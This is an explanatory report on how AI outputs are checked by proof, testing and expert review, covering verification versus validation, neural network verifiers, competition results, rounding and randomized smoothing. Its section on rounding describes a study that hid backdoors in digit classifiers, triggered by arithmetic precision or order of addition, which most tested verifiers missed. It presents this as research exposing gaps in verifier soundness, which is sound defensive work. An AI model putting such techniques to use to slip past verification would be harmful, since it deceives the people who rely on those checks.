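# Checking AI Outputs by Proof, Testing and Professional Review

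## What it means to check a system, an output and a decision

People who rely on AI systems to sort patients, draft legal documents, write software or prove theorems need ways to tell whether the results are right. Logicians and computer scientists prove statements about a program or a model. Test engineers run a system on a sample of cases and count its errors. Doctors, lawyers and other professionals read an output and judge it using their knowledge of the subject and sometimes written rules. These methods differ in cost, in what they guarantee, in who can use them and in what they check. The last difference is easy to overlook when people call the result of any of these methods "verified" or "validated".

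### One classifier, three things to check

In an invented example, a hospital emergency department runs a triage classifier, a program that reads six numbers for each arriving adult (age, heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure, temperature and blood oxygen saturation) and returns "see now" or "can wait". A 58-year-old woman comes in with an aching jaw. Her numbers are close to normal, the classifier returns "can wait", and the triage nurse sends her to the waiting room.

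Somebody could check the system, the output or the decision here. The system means the classifier's behaviour over all the patients it might assess. The output is one label for one woman. The decision is what the nurse did with that label, and the hospital answers for it.

A good result for the system, the output or the decision does not guarantee a good result for the other two. A classifier that is right for 90% of patients still gives the wrong label to the other 10%. A wrong label does no harm if the nurse overrules it, and a sound tool can lead to a bad decision if someone uses it for a question it does not answer. *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of such misuse. INFLUENCE, a Dutch tool, estimates the risk that breast cancer will return in patients who have completed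 curative treatment. One study applied it to the choice of first treatment, and the resulting recommendations were inadequate.

An AI system's output still needs checking when a person makes the decision. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in UK and EU public services, points out that having a human decision-maker does not settle the earlier question of what justifies relying on the system's account. An official who works from an AI summary of the evidence bases the decision on whatever the summary included.

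### Verification and validation

Any check needs a statement of what counts as correct. A specification is a precise statement of what a system or an output must satisfy. One clause for the triage classifier might require that every adult with an oxygen saturation below 90 percent gets "see now", whatever the other five numbers are.

Verification means checking whether the system or output meets the specification, while validation means checking whether the specification is what the hospital needs. *From Natural Language Requirements to Graphical User Interfaces* (2026) quotes the software engineer Barry Boehm's 1984 slogan for the difference, in which verification is about whether we are "building the product right" and validation is about whether we are "building the right product". *A Theory-driven Interpretation and Elaboration of Verification and Validation* (2025) cites authors who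 find this distinction insufficient and want separate terms for checks on the requirements and checks on the finished system.

The word "validation" causes confusion because it has two meanings. Machine-learning developers often use it for tuning a model during training. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), asks device makers to avoid that usage in their submissions. It quotes the definition then in US regulations, under which validation means objective evidence that "the particular requirements for a specific intended use can be consistently fulfilled", and a developer's "validation accuracy" may not provide that evidence.

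A proof can settle only verification, and the form of the statement shows why. Write *f* for the classifier and *x* for the six numbers of one patient. The proof establishes

for every *x*: if *P*(*x*), then *Q*(*f*(*x*)),

where *P*(*x*) is the condition on the input (saturation below 90, the other numbers within stated ranges) and *Q*(*f*(*x*)) is the condition on the output (the label is "see now"). Whether 90 is the right cut-off appears nowhere in it. Suppose a clerk types 80 for 90. The proof still goes through, because a classifier that gives "see now" to everyone below 90 also gives it to everyone below 80. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) divides the work in the same way: somebody chooses the definitions, verification establishes the implication under them, and validation assesses whether they capture the intended request. It warns in particular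 about specifications that restrict the inputs to an easy case and so leave out the behaviour somebody asked for.

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software in which the requirement is to sort a list, but the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets that specification, since nothing in an empty list is out of order. The paper's benchmark includes 182 small examples in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, in which the English requirement and the formal specification disagree. In one, the requirement is to remove the first element of an array, but the specification describes removing the last. Dafny's verifier passes all 182. The benchmark was designed that way, so this result doesn't estimate how often such mismatches occur in practice, but it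 does show that a verifier can't catch them. Evidence of a mismatch has to come from outside the proof, for instance from a physician who reads the rule about saturation and asks why the number is 80.

### Counterexamples and verifiers

A counterexample is a specific case in which a claimed property or answer is false. If the classifier labels a 31-year-old with a saturation of 88 and five normal numbers "can wait", that patient is a counterexample to the saturation rule. A verifier is a program that checks a network against a specification. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes its work as a search for a counterexample, in which it either finds an *x* for which *P* is true and *Q* is false or concludes that there is none.

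Counterexamples are very useful in practice because anyone who can run the classifier can confirm one. The yearly contest for neural network verifiers relies on this. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers generally do not know the true answers beforehand. When two tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation must supply an input on which the network breaks the specification. A correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150.

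That scoring reflects how much damage a wrong "yes" does. A sound verifier never reports that a property holds when it does not. A complete verifier, given enough time, always determines whether the property holds. Many useful verifiers are sound but incomplete. *FAME* (2026) explains that they return "unknown" because they compute bounds guaranteed to contain everything the network can do, and those bounds may be too loose. Suppose the triage classifier computes an urgency score and returns "see now" at 0.5 or above. For patients with low saturation, the true scores run from 0.55 to 0.93, so the rule holds. If the verifier can establish only that the scores lie between 0.48 and 0.97, it has to return "unknown".

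Some papers define completeness more loosely. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier complete if it returns "true" for every property that is true. A program that searches for counterexamples and approves whenever it finds none is complete in that sense, but it is not sound, because it also approves when the search misses a counterexample. Anyone who treats a passed test as proof likewise assumes that no counterexample exists because none was found.

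### Reference answers, approvals and rejections

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) lists the parts of a software test as an input, a program, an output and an "oracle" that decides whether the output is correct, and calls the oracle the difficult part. The oracle supplies the reference answer, which is the correct result that a test compares with the output. The reference answer is easy to find for a function that identifies leap years. For 1900, it is "not a leap year".

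Triage decisions are much harder to check. To judge whether "can wait" was right for a man who came in last March, the hospital could use the label the nurse gave him then, the opinion of three senior physicians who reread his file, or whether he needed intensive care within a day. These will sometimes disagree. If the nurse's label is the reference, the test measures agreement with the nurse, including the nurse's mistakes. Mughal and Bilal note the same weakness in software tests that treat the existing code as correct, because such tests catch later changes but miss the bug already there. They advise asking what one would point to in defending a verdict. In just over half of the 83 studies they reviewed, the oracle used no specification.

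Suppose the hospital adds a check on each label. The check either approves the label or refuses it, and a refusal sends the patient to a full assessment. A false approval is a wrong output that the check approves. A false rejection is a right output that the check refuses. Precision is the share of approved outputs that are right, and recall is the share of right outputs that the check approves. Here are three possible checks on the same 1,000 labels, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong.

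| Check | Right, approved | Wrong, approved (false approvals) | Right, refused (false rejections) | Wrong, refused | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 900 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 90% | 100% |
| Approves selectively | 720 | 10 | 180 | 90 | 98.6% | 80% |
| Approves nothing | 0 | 0 | 900 | 100 | undefined | 0% |

The selective check approves 730 labels, of which 720 are right, so its precision is 98.6 percent. It approves 720 of the 900 right labels, so its recall is 80 percent. The check that approves nothing is sound, because it never approves a wrong label, but it is useless, because the staff must still assess all 1,000 patients. A claim of "no false approvals" therefore means little without the recall.

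Meyer makes the same point in *Soundness and Completeness* with the example of a bank that stops fraud by refusing every card payment. He adds, from experience with tools that look for errors in programs, that false alarms make these tools fail because people lose patience and stop reading the warnings. He defines precision differently from the definition above, as the share of rejected cases that are actually wrong. By his definition, the selective check has a precision of 90 out of 270, or 33 percent, rather than 98.6 percent.

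The table also counts all errors equally. The ten false approvals could be ten people with sprained ankles whom a doctor sees too early, or ten people with heart attacks who are left in the waiting room.

### What each check can miss

The triage classifier can be checked in three ways. The hospital tests it on 1,000 past patients, a verification team proves the saturation rule for every input in a stated region, and a clinician examines the woman with the aching jaw. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes testing as lightweight and widely applicable but limited to finitely many inputs, and proof as providing a mathematical guarantee but requiring a richer specification.

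The test shows how the classifier did on real patients, with the mix of ages and illnesses they had. It can miss whatever was rare or absent among them. A condition that affects one patient in 5,000 has about an 82 percent chance of being absent from the sample. The sample may also come from a different setting than the one where the classifier will be used. According to *From Conventional to Intelligent Triage*, a systematic review of AI triage in emergency departments, most studies used past data from a single centre and few tested their models anywhere else.

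The proof has no such gaps inside its region, where it covers even combinations of the six numbers that no patient has ever had. It guarantees nothing outside the region, so it does not cover a child or a patient with a missing blood pressure. A proof also establishes only the chosen property. A popular one is robustness, which means that small changes to an input, within a stated limit, do not change the output's class. If the woman's heart rate could be two beats higher or lower without altering her label, the classifier is robust at that point, but "can wait" may still be wrong for her at every one of those heart rates. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) defines formal verification as proving or disproving properties of a computer system "or its formal model", but a proof about the model may not hold for the system itself. Szász and colleagues show that a proof about a network in exact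 arithmetic need not hold for the deployed network, which rounds its numbers.

The clinician can notice what neither method had as an input. The woman is sweating, and an ache in the jaw can be a sign of a heart attack. In *Integrating AI-based triage in primary care*, Swedish staff interviewed about an AI triage tool said its report could be out of date by the time they saw the patient. They also said that some patients had not understood the questions and that important information was sometimes missing. The staff mostly turned to the patient's own description of the problem. A test on completed questionnaires would not have revealed these problems. But the clinician sees one patient at a time, and cannot tell from her whether the classifier fails women of her age in general. Clinicians also make mistakes, including deferring to the label.

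### Who the domain professionals are

A domain professional, such as a clinician or lawyer, is an expert in the subject of a decision but not in machine learning or logic. The triage nurse and the physician who would question the 80 percent rule are both examples. Much validation depends on these professionals because they know what the specification should require. They usually have little time, no access to the model or its test data, and no formal training in machine learning or logic.

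The evidence on this comes from small studies of clinicians. *Differences in technical and clinical perspectives on AI validation in cancer imaging* surveyed 19 clinical respondents. It reports that 80 percent said they did not know how to analyse a model's errors, and 47.4 percent did not know how to check robustness. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care*, a review, likewise found that clinicians had deep medical expertise but lacked systematic training in AI. Most of the eight clinicians whom Mingels and colleagues interviewed in the Netherlands had a fairly modest request. They wanted to compare their patient with the population on which the developers trained the model, but developers' reports are often too technical for that. Of the 26 clinicians invited to these interviews, eight declined for lack of time, and ten more gave no reason.

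The US FDA's final guidance on clinical decision support, from January 2026, explains when such software is not regulated as a medical device. One condition is that a clinician can independently review the basis of each recommendation. To support this review, the agency recommends describing the data behind the software and the results of its clinical studies in plain language, and flagging missing or corrupted inputs for the patient being treated. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. An emergency triage label supports this kind of decision, so most of the checking has to happen before the patient arrives.

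## Proving properties of a neural network

A triage nurse has no time to check each "urgent" label a classifier assigns, but a verification team can prove properties of the classifier before the hospital starts using it. This is possible because most neural networks consist of simple arithmetic. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and usually passes the sum through a ReLU (rectified linear unit). A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*). The sums are linear, and the ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so a network of these parts is piecewise linear, and it is difficult to verify because it can have so many pieces.

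### From a network to a list of constraints

Take a very small network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between −1 and 1, and the output

*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂).

Suppose the specification requires that *y* never exceed 2.5. Write *z*₁ and *z*₂ for the two sums and *h*₁ and *h*₂ for what the ReLUs make of them. The network then becomes a list of statements:

- −1 ≤ *x*₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ *x*₂ ≤ 1
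- *z*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *z*₂ = *x*₁ − *x*₂
- either *z*₁ ≥ 0 and *h*₁ = *z*₁, or *z*₁ ≤ 0 and *h*₁ = 0
- either *z*₂ ≥ 0 and *h*₂ = *z*₂, or *z*₂ ≤ 0 and *h*₂ = 0
- *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

The verifier adds the opposite of the specification, *y* > 2.5, and checks whether all the statements can be true at once. Any numbers that satisfy them are a counterexample. If no such numbers exist, the specification holds for every input in the region.

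An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic statements can all be true together, accepts the list as it stands. Other tools replace each "either/or" with a switch *a* that must be 0 or 1. Both sums here lie between −2 and 2, and for such a *z* four inequalities are enough:

*h* ≥ 0, *h* ≥ *z*, *h* ≤ 2*a*, *h* ≤ *z* + 2(1 − *a*).

When *a* = 1, the second and fourth constraints force *h* = *z*. When *a* = 0, the first and third force *h* = 0. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem with existing general-purpose solvers.

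### Why exact verification is hard

Each ReLU's input can be positive or negative, so *n* ReLUs give 2ⁿ combinations. The ACAS Xu networks, a common test case, output turn advisories to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each network has only 300 neurons, but that still gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits.

A cleverer method might avoid most of them, but probably not on every network. As Szász and colleagues note, Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that the exact problem is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in all cases.

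Proving properties of a ReLU network can be hard because the network can encode a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle asks whether a set of true/false variables can be assigned so that every clause in a list is true, where a clause looks like "*a* or *b* or not *c*". Write 1 for true and 0 for false. This clause fails only when *a* = 0, *b* = 0 and *c* = 1, and ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*) equals 1 in that case and 0 in the other seven. With one such neuron per clause, the network can count the failed clauses. To rule out values between 0 and 1, the network also computes ReLU(*a*) − 2·ReLU(*a* − ½) for each variable, which is 0 when *a* is 0 or 1 and positive in between, and adds up the results. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes both totals zero. A verifier that could quickly check this for any network could therefore solve any 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and computer scientists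 have looked for a fast way to do that for decades without finding one.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, though. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a benchmark of 100 networks built from random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables. Three of the seven ranked tools solved the whole benchmark.

### Bound propagation

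Verifiers usually begin by computing a range that is certain to contain the network's output. This takes less computation than an exact search, and it proves the property if the range is narrow enough.

Interval bound propagation computes a range for each value in the network, layer by layer. In the small example, *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *x*₁ − *x*₂ each lie between −2 and 2. After the ReLUs, *h*₁ and *h*₂ each lie between 0 and 2, so *y* is at most 4. This bound is correct but loose, because the calculation treats the two neurons as independent even though they share the same inputs. They can't both reach 2 at once, since *h*₁ reaches 2 only when *x*₂ is 1 and *h*₂ only when *x*₂ is −1.

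Linear relaxation keeps track of the inputs. Between −2 and 2, the graph of the ReLU never rises above the straight line from (−2, 0) to (2, 2), whose equation is *z*/2 + 1. Hence

*h*₁ ≤ (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 + 1 and *h*₂ ≤ (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/2 + 1.

The verifier adds the two lines, which cancels *x*₂ and gives *y* ≤ *x*₁ + 2. Since *x*₁ is at most 1, *y* is at most 3. This takes two additions and doesn't require checking separate cases, and the same calculation runs quickly on graphics processors for networks with millions of weights.

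A bound of 3 would prove that *y* ≤ 3.5. It is too loose to prove that *y* ≤ 2.5, so a tool that stopped here would have to return "unknown".

### Branch and bound

Splitting on the signs of the two sums removes the looseness, because each ReLU is exactly linear once its sign is known:

- Both sums positive or zero: *y* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂) + (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 2*x*₁, which is at most 2.
- Only the first positive: *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, at most 2.
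- Only the second positive: *y* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, at most 2.
- Neither positive: *y* = 0.

The maximum is therefore 2, so the specification holds. The network reaches this maximum whenever *x*₁ = 1. If the claim had been *y* ≤ 1.5, the input (1, 0) would have been a counterexample.

Checking every case is hopeless for 300 neurons, so verifiers mix splitting with bounding. This method, branch and bound, splits only where the cheap bound fails. Suppose the verifier first splits on the sign of *z*₁ alone. Where *z*₁ ≤ 0, *h*₁ is 0, and the line for *h*₂ gives *y* ≤ *z*₂/2 + 1 ≤ 2, so this branch needs no more work. Where *z*₁ ≥ 0, *h*₁ equals *z*₁, and the bound becomes

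*y* ≤ (*x*₁ + *x*₂) + (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/2 + 1 = 1.5*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂ + 1,

which can still reach 3. Only this branch has to split again, on the sign of *z*₂, and both halves then come out at 2 or less. The verifier closed three branches instead of four. On a large network the saving can be enormous, though nobody can promise it in advance.

Verification is also easier over a small region. If *x*₁ lies between 0.5 and 1 and *x*₂ between −0.4 and 0.4, both sums are at least 0.1. Neither ReLU's input can change sign, so *y* = 2*x*₁ and there are no cases to split. Verifiers can therefore often prove or disprove a property near one particular input, even when the network's whole input space is too large to verify.

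The 2026 competition gives a rough measure of how much splitting helps. One entry, SuperSimple, is a deliberately minimal tool that searches for a counterexample and then tries bound propagation, without splitting. According to Ladner and colleagues, it proved 544 properties in the main track, while the winner, which uses branch and bound, proved 1,982. On the ACAS Xu networks, the figures were 54 and 139.

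### What the competition results show

Eight teams entered VNN-COMP 2025. One withdrew, and the organisers ranked the other seven teams' tools in July. They ran the tools on rented machines of equal cost, using 16 regular benchmarks and nine in an extended track. Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The teams had to choose their settings before the organisers published the final test sets.

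The points per instance were the same as in 2026, so one wrong answer cancelled fifteen correct ones. The best tool on each benchmark scored 100 and the others scored in proportion, so the highest possible total was 1,600. The regular track had 2,699 instances.

| Tool | Main approach | Score | Instances solved | Wrong or unsupported answers, strict rule | The same, with a small tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
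| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds, branch and bound | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | SMT-style search with bounds | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | Enclosing shapes, branch and bound | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | Enclosing shapes, splitting | 987.2 | 1,872 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | Enclosing shapes, exact or loose | 796.4 | 1,101 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | Enclosing shapes, several levels of detail | 740.3 | 1,596 | 0 | 0 |
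| SobolBox | Sampling and optimisation | 593.3 | 1,439 | 55 | 437 |

(The tolerance in the last column concerns rounding, which comes up below.)

Unlike the others, SobolBox samples inputs, looks for the extreme outputs nearby, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound, and the last column shows how risky they can be.

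α,β-CROWN left 124 instances unsolved, all of them on image classifiers. Its success rate of 95 percent also owes something to the choice of problems. A single benchmark of sentence classifiers, with about 4,000 parameters (adjustable weights) each, supplied 1,080 of the instances, and without it the rate is 92 percent. The α,β-CROWN team itself proposed four of the 16 regular benchmarks.

The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but larger networks were not consistently harder to verify. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 instances on the largest network, VGGNet-16, where some of the properties allow a change to only one pixel. It settled 129 of 200 instances on the CIFAR-100 image classifiers, which have at most 3.8 million parameters. That benchmark excluded images that plain bound propagation could verify.

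Progress is easier to judge on a fixed problem, such as verifying the ACAS Xu networks. When researchers first tried this, runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. Engineers can now also do this kind of verification in ordinary engineering software. MATLAB has had an interface to the verifier α,β-CROWN since release R2026a, and MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows users how to verify these same networks. An engineer can follow the example, but a clinician would still need someone to write the properties.

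The July 2026 round had 13 tools and 3,373 regular instances. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 instances (94 percent) and giving one wrong answer. Vibecheck came a close second, solving 3,108 with no wrong answers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That result is impressive but slightly uncomfortable, because a verifier is a program too and can contain bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 wrong or unsupported answers. The organisers' long-term answer is to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, as some researchers' tools already do.

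### Proved robust, and possibly wrong

Many of the competition's properties concern robustness. In the definition that Szász and colleagues use, a network is robust at an input *x*\* if

for every *x* within distance ε of *x*\*: label(*x*) = label(*x*\*).

The right-hand side is the network's own label for *x*\*, so a robust label can still be wrong. A triage classifier that returned "can wait" for every patient would satisfy this condition at every input and for any ε.

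The formula is also so demanding that networks trained to satisfy it lose accuracy. Ladner and colleagues list results for networks trained for provable robustness on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When each colour value may change by up to 2 steps on the 255-step scale, one network labels 83.5 percent of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN can certify a correct and robust label for 66.0 percent. When the values may change by up to 8 steps, another network of the same design labels 57.2 percent correctly, with 35.5 percent certified. A robustness proof could also cover some of the 43 percent of images that the second network labels incorrectly.

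Proving a triage classifier correct would naturally mean proving that it detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A formal specification must state this condition in terms of the classifier's inputs, which are six numbers. A patient with sepsis and a patient with a cold who has just run up the stairs can have the same six numbers. The classifier must give both the same label, so no classifier with these inputs could satisfy "see now exactly when the patient has sepsis". More inputs would reduce the overlap but would not produce a formula for sepsis. Doctors diagnose it from a patient's history, laboratory results and how the illness develops, and they sometimes disagree.

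Engineers can state narrower requirements. A benchmark from Collins Aerospace concerns networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. It has three kinds of property:

- Robustness: the estimate stays stable when between 2 and 16 readings change by 5 to 40 percent.
- Monotonicity: the estimate moves in the expected direction when readings shift by 5 to 20 percent.
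- If-then rules: certain ranges of readings must lead to an estimate within an expected range.

Six of the seven tools settled all 62 instances in 2025. A hospital could ask for similar properties. For example, if two patients differ only in oxygen saturation, the network should never give the less urgent label to the one with the lower value. This rule compares two runs of the same network, which the competition's specification language could not express until its second version came out in 2026.

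Language is harder still. The safeNLP benchmark tests sentence classifiers that recognise two kinds of message to a chatbot: questions about whether it is human, and medical queries. For each sentence, the benchmark uses variants with the same meaning, and a language model turns each variant into a list of 30 numbers, which can be treated as a point. A verifier must then prove that the classifier gives the right class everywhere in the smallest box around those points. α,β-CROWN proved this for 433 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 647. Both results are hard to translate back into English, because a new paraphrase may fall outside a proved box and a counterexample is a list of numbers that may not correspond to any sentence.

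### Rounding

So far the arithmetic has been exact, but computers round. In ordinary double precision, the next number the machine can store after 2⁵³ is 2⁵³ + 2, so 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³. Suppose a computer has to add 512 ones and 2⁵³, then subtract 2⁵³. If it adds the ones together first, it gets 512. If it starts from 2⁵³ and adds the ones one at a time, each addition rounds back to 2⁵³, and the final subtraction gives 0.

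A verifier can allow for its own rounding by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which guarantees that its bounds contain the exact answer, 512. But if it adds the ones first, both bounds are 512, while the deployed network may compute 0. Szász and colleagues call a tool theoretically sound if its bounds hold for exact arithmetic and practically sound if they hold for the network as deployed. They proved that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness.

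They then built networks to exploit the gap. They took a classifier of handwritten digits and used sums like the one above to hide a backdoor that changed the network's labels when it detected a certain precision or order of addition. One version classified 98.11 percent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 percent in 32-bit. In another, the accuracy depended on how many images the program processed together. On a graphics processor running PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, it was 98.11 percent with ten images at a time and 0.11 percent with one.

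The team ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations overall, on these networks. All ten configurations detected the easiest ordering backdoor, but six missed a harder one. All ten missed the precision backdoor and the hardest ordering backdoor, though the hardest ordering backdoor never activated in any of the eight computing environments the team tried.

These faults were planted deliberately, so the experiment does not estimate how often rounding causes faults in a network that nobody has tampered with. The result matters most to a buyer who does not trust the supplier.

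The competition provides some evidence about networks without backdoors. In 2025 the organisers found that the same counterexample could violate a specification on one machine and satisfy it on another, so they scored the tools both strictly and with a tolerance of one millionth. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, NNV reported that the property held in 190 of the 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples in 29, so the two contradicted each other at least 19 times. NNV lost no points and won the benchmark under the strict rule, but received 19 penalties and scored zero when the tolerance was applied.

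A tolerance loosens the specification, so one tool can prove the original property while another correctly finds a case that breaks only the loosened one. Since 2026 the organisers have required a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly, and they compute the output in one fixed software environment. A tool still earns points for a counterexample whose output falls short by no more than 0.0001, but that counterexample can no longer be used to prove another tool wrong.

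PyRAT's developers, most of them at the French research institute CEA-List, are among the few who explicitly promise floating-point soundness. They made the claim without qualification in 2025, but in 2026 they restricted it to runs on ordinary processors, excluding graphics processors. PyRAT was not among the tools that Szász and colleagues attacked, but their argument suggests asking whether its bounds cover the network as it runs on the hospital's machine or only the network computed in exact arithmetic. They see two ways to make it realistic to promise bounds that cover the machine. The operator can fix the precision and order of every operation so that the verifier can follow the same steps, or the network can use fixed-point arithmetic, in which the rounding error has a known limit.

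### Transformers

The transformer, the design behind large language models, adds a further difficulty because its attention layers multiply computed quantities together and pass them through exponentials. These functions are curved, so the verifier can't split them into linear pieces and has to enclose them between straight lines.

The competition's main test of this uses two vision transformers, which classify small photographs. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, made both networks shallow and narrow. One has two layers and the other three, and each has between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. The team also replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with one that is easier to verify. The networks label about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly.

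In 2025 the tools had to prove robustness to a change of one step in 255. α,β-CROWN succeeded on 125 of 200 images, PyRAT on 83 and NeuralSAT on 67. The proposers had left out the easiest images, which a basic method could verify, and the hardest, for which an attack had found a counterexample. Three tools also settled all 21 instances on a set of image generators, some with transformer layers, but only five input numbers vary in those instances.

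These proofs are far from covering a chatbot. Large language models have billions of parameters, and the 2025 and 2026 reports describe no benchmark that requires a guarantee about the text such a model writes. safeNLP does involve a language model, but the proof covers only the small classifier that reads the numbers the language model produces. Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by members of the NeuralSAT team, *ZonoGPT*, which works towards verifying large GPT models. For networks that can't yet be verified by proof, developers use statistical methods such as randomized smoothing and conformal prediction, whose guarantees hold with a stated probability.

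### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want guarantees for much more general systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) argues that AI systems may soon be at least as critical as existing critical infrastructure, and should then meet safety standards at least as strict. Above certain levels of risk or capability, developers would have to show that their systems are safe. The approach has three parts: a mathematical model of the world in which the system acts, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that certifies that the system meets the specification in that model.

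Andrew Dickson disputes the first part in his essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that proofs work on systems whose rules somebody has written down in full, and that biology, chemistry and much of physics have no such rules for the dangers that worry people most. He adds that even with the rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions well enough to derive a strong guarantee.

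Two of the competition's benchmarks contain a small world model. One tests whether a neural controller keeps a small drone stable. It replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them, and α,β-CROWN proved 68 of the 80 properties and refuted the other 12. The other benchmark tests a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. Because nobody can list every image a camera might record, a generative network produces the images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Five tools proved 59 of the 60 properties and refuted the last. These proofs are guarantees of the kind that Dalrymple and his co-authors want, but they apply only to the simulated drone and the generated runway images.

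This problem is manageable for a drone, because engineers can measure how far the model differs from the real machine, widen the model to cover the error and prove the property again. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* asks for evidence that justifies "high confidence", which allows cautious models and limits on the probability of harm. Dickson's objection is much stronger against a general assistant, where harm depends on what people do with its answers. Nobody has a model of that behavior with a known margin of error, so a verifier has nothing yet to check the assistant against.

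## Statistical guarantees for large models and single predictions

Exact verification needs a network's weights. Randomized smoothing and conformal prediction require only running the model and reading its output, so they also work for very large networks and for commercial models whose weights are secret. Smoothing guarantees robustness around one input. Conformal prediction replaces a single label with a set of labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate.

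### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a smoothed classifier *g* from any classifier *f*. To classify an input *x*, *g* makes many copies of *x*, adds random noise to every number in each copy, runs *f* on all the copies, and returns the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

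Let *pA* be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and *pB* the probability that it gets the runner-up. Then *g* gives the same label to every input closer to *x* than

*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*)).

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because 90 percent of the area under the curve lies to the left of 1.28, and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.25, *pA* = 0.9 and *pB* = 0.1, the radius is 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32.

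The distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Cohen and his co-authors explain that, in a photograph, a radius of 1 allows one pixel to change by 255 steps (the whole scale) or 1,000 pixels to change by 8 steps each. A radius of 0.32 therefore allows one pixel to change by about 82 steps.

With two labels, the reason is easy to see. Moving the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. Among all *f* that give 90 percent of the copies the same label, the majority changes soonest when *f* divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to the move. That boundary is 1.28σ from the cloud's centre, so the cloud has to move 0.32 before half of it has crossed. Because this is the worst case for any such *f*, the theorem assumes nothing about how *f* works or how it was trained. But the certificate applies only to *g*, so a hospital that certifies *g* and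 then runs *f* on its patients has no guarantee.

### What smoothing costs

Nobody can calculate *pA* exactly for a neural network, so the program uses a lower bound estimated from a sample. Cohen and his co-authors used 100 noisy copies to pick the label and another 100,000 to bound *pA*, with at most a 0.1 percent chance of certifying too large a radius. Small samples give much smaller radii. If 90 of 100 copies agree, the lower bound at that confidence is about 0.78, and the radius is 0.19 instead of the 0.32 it would be if *pA* were known to be 0.9.

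Certifying one photograph from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, took 110 seconds. With 100 copies, the program could label an image without a certificate in 0.15 seconds, but it declined to answer for 12 percent of images. The 100,000 runs for a single certificate cost almost nothing with a small triage classifier, but they could be very expensive with a commercial model that charges per call.

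Smoothing also lowers accuracy, even when developers train the network on noisy images. In the ImageNet experiment, one smoothed classifier labelled 67 percent of images correctly, and 49 percent were both correct and certified at a radius of 0.5. At a radius of 2, the best figures were 57 and 19 percent.

The shape of the certified region is another limitation. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that ordinary Gaussian noise certifies only a round region, which is why researchers have tried other kinds of noise. A round region makes little sense for raw triage data because it would treat a change of one degree in temperature like a change of one heartbeat per minute. The developers would first have to rescale the six numbers, and they would need a clinician to say which changes are comparable.

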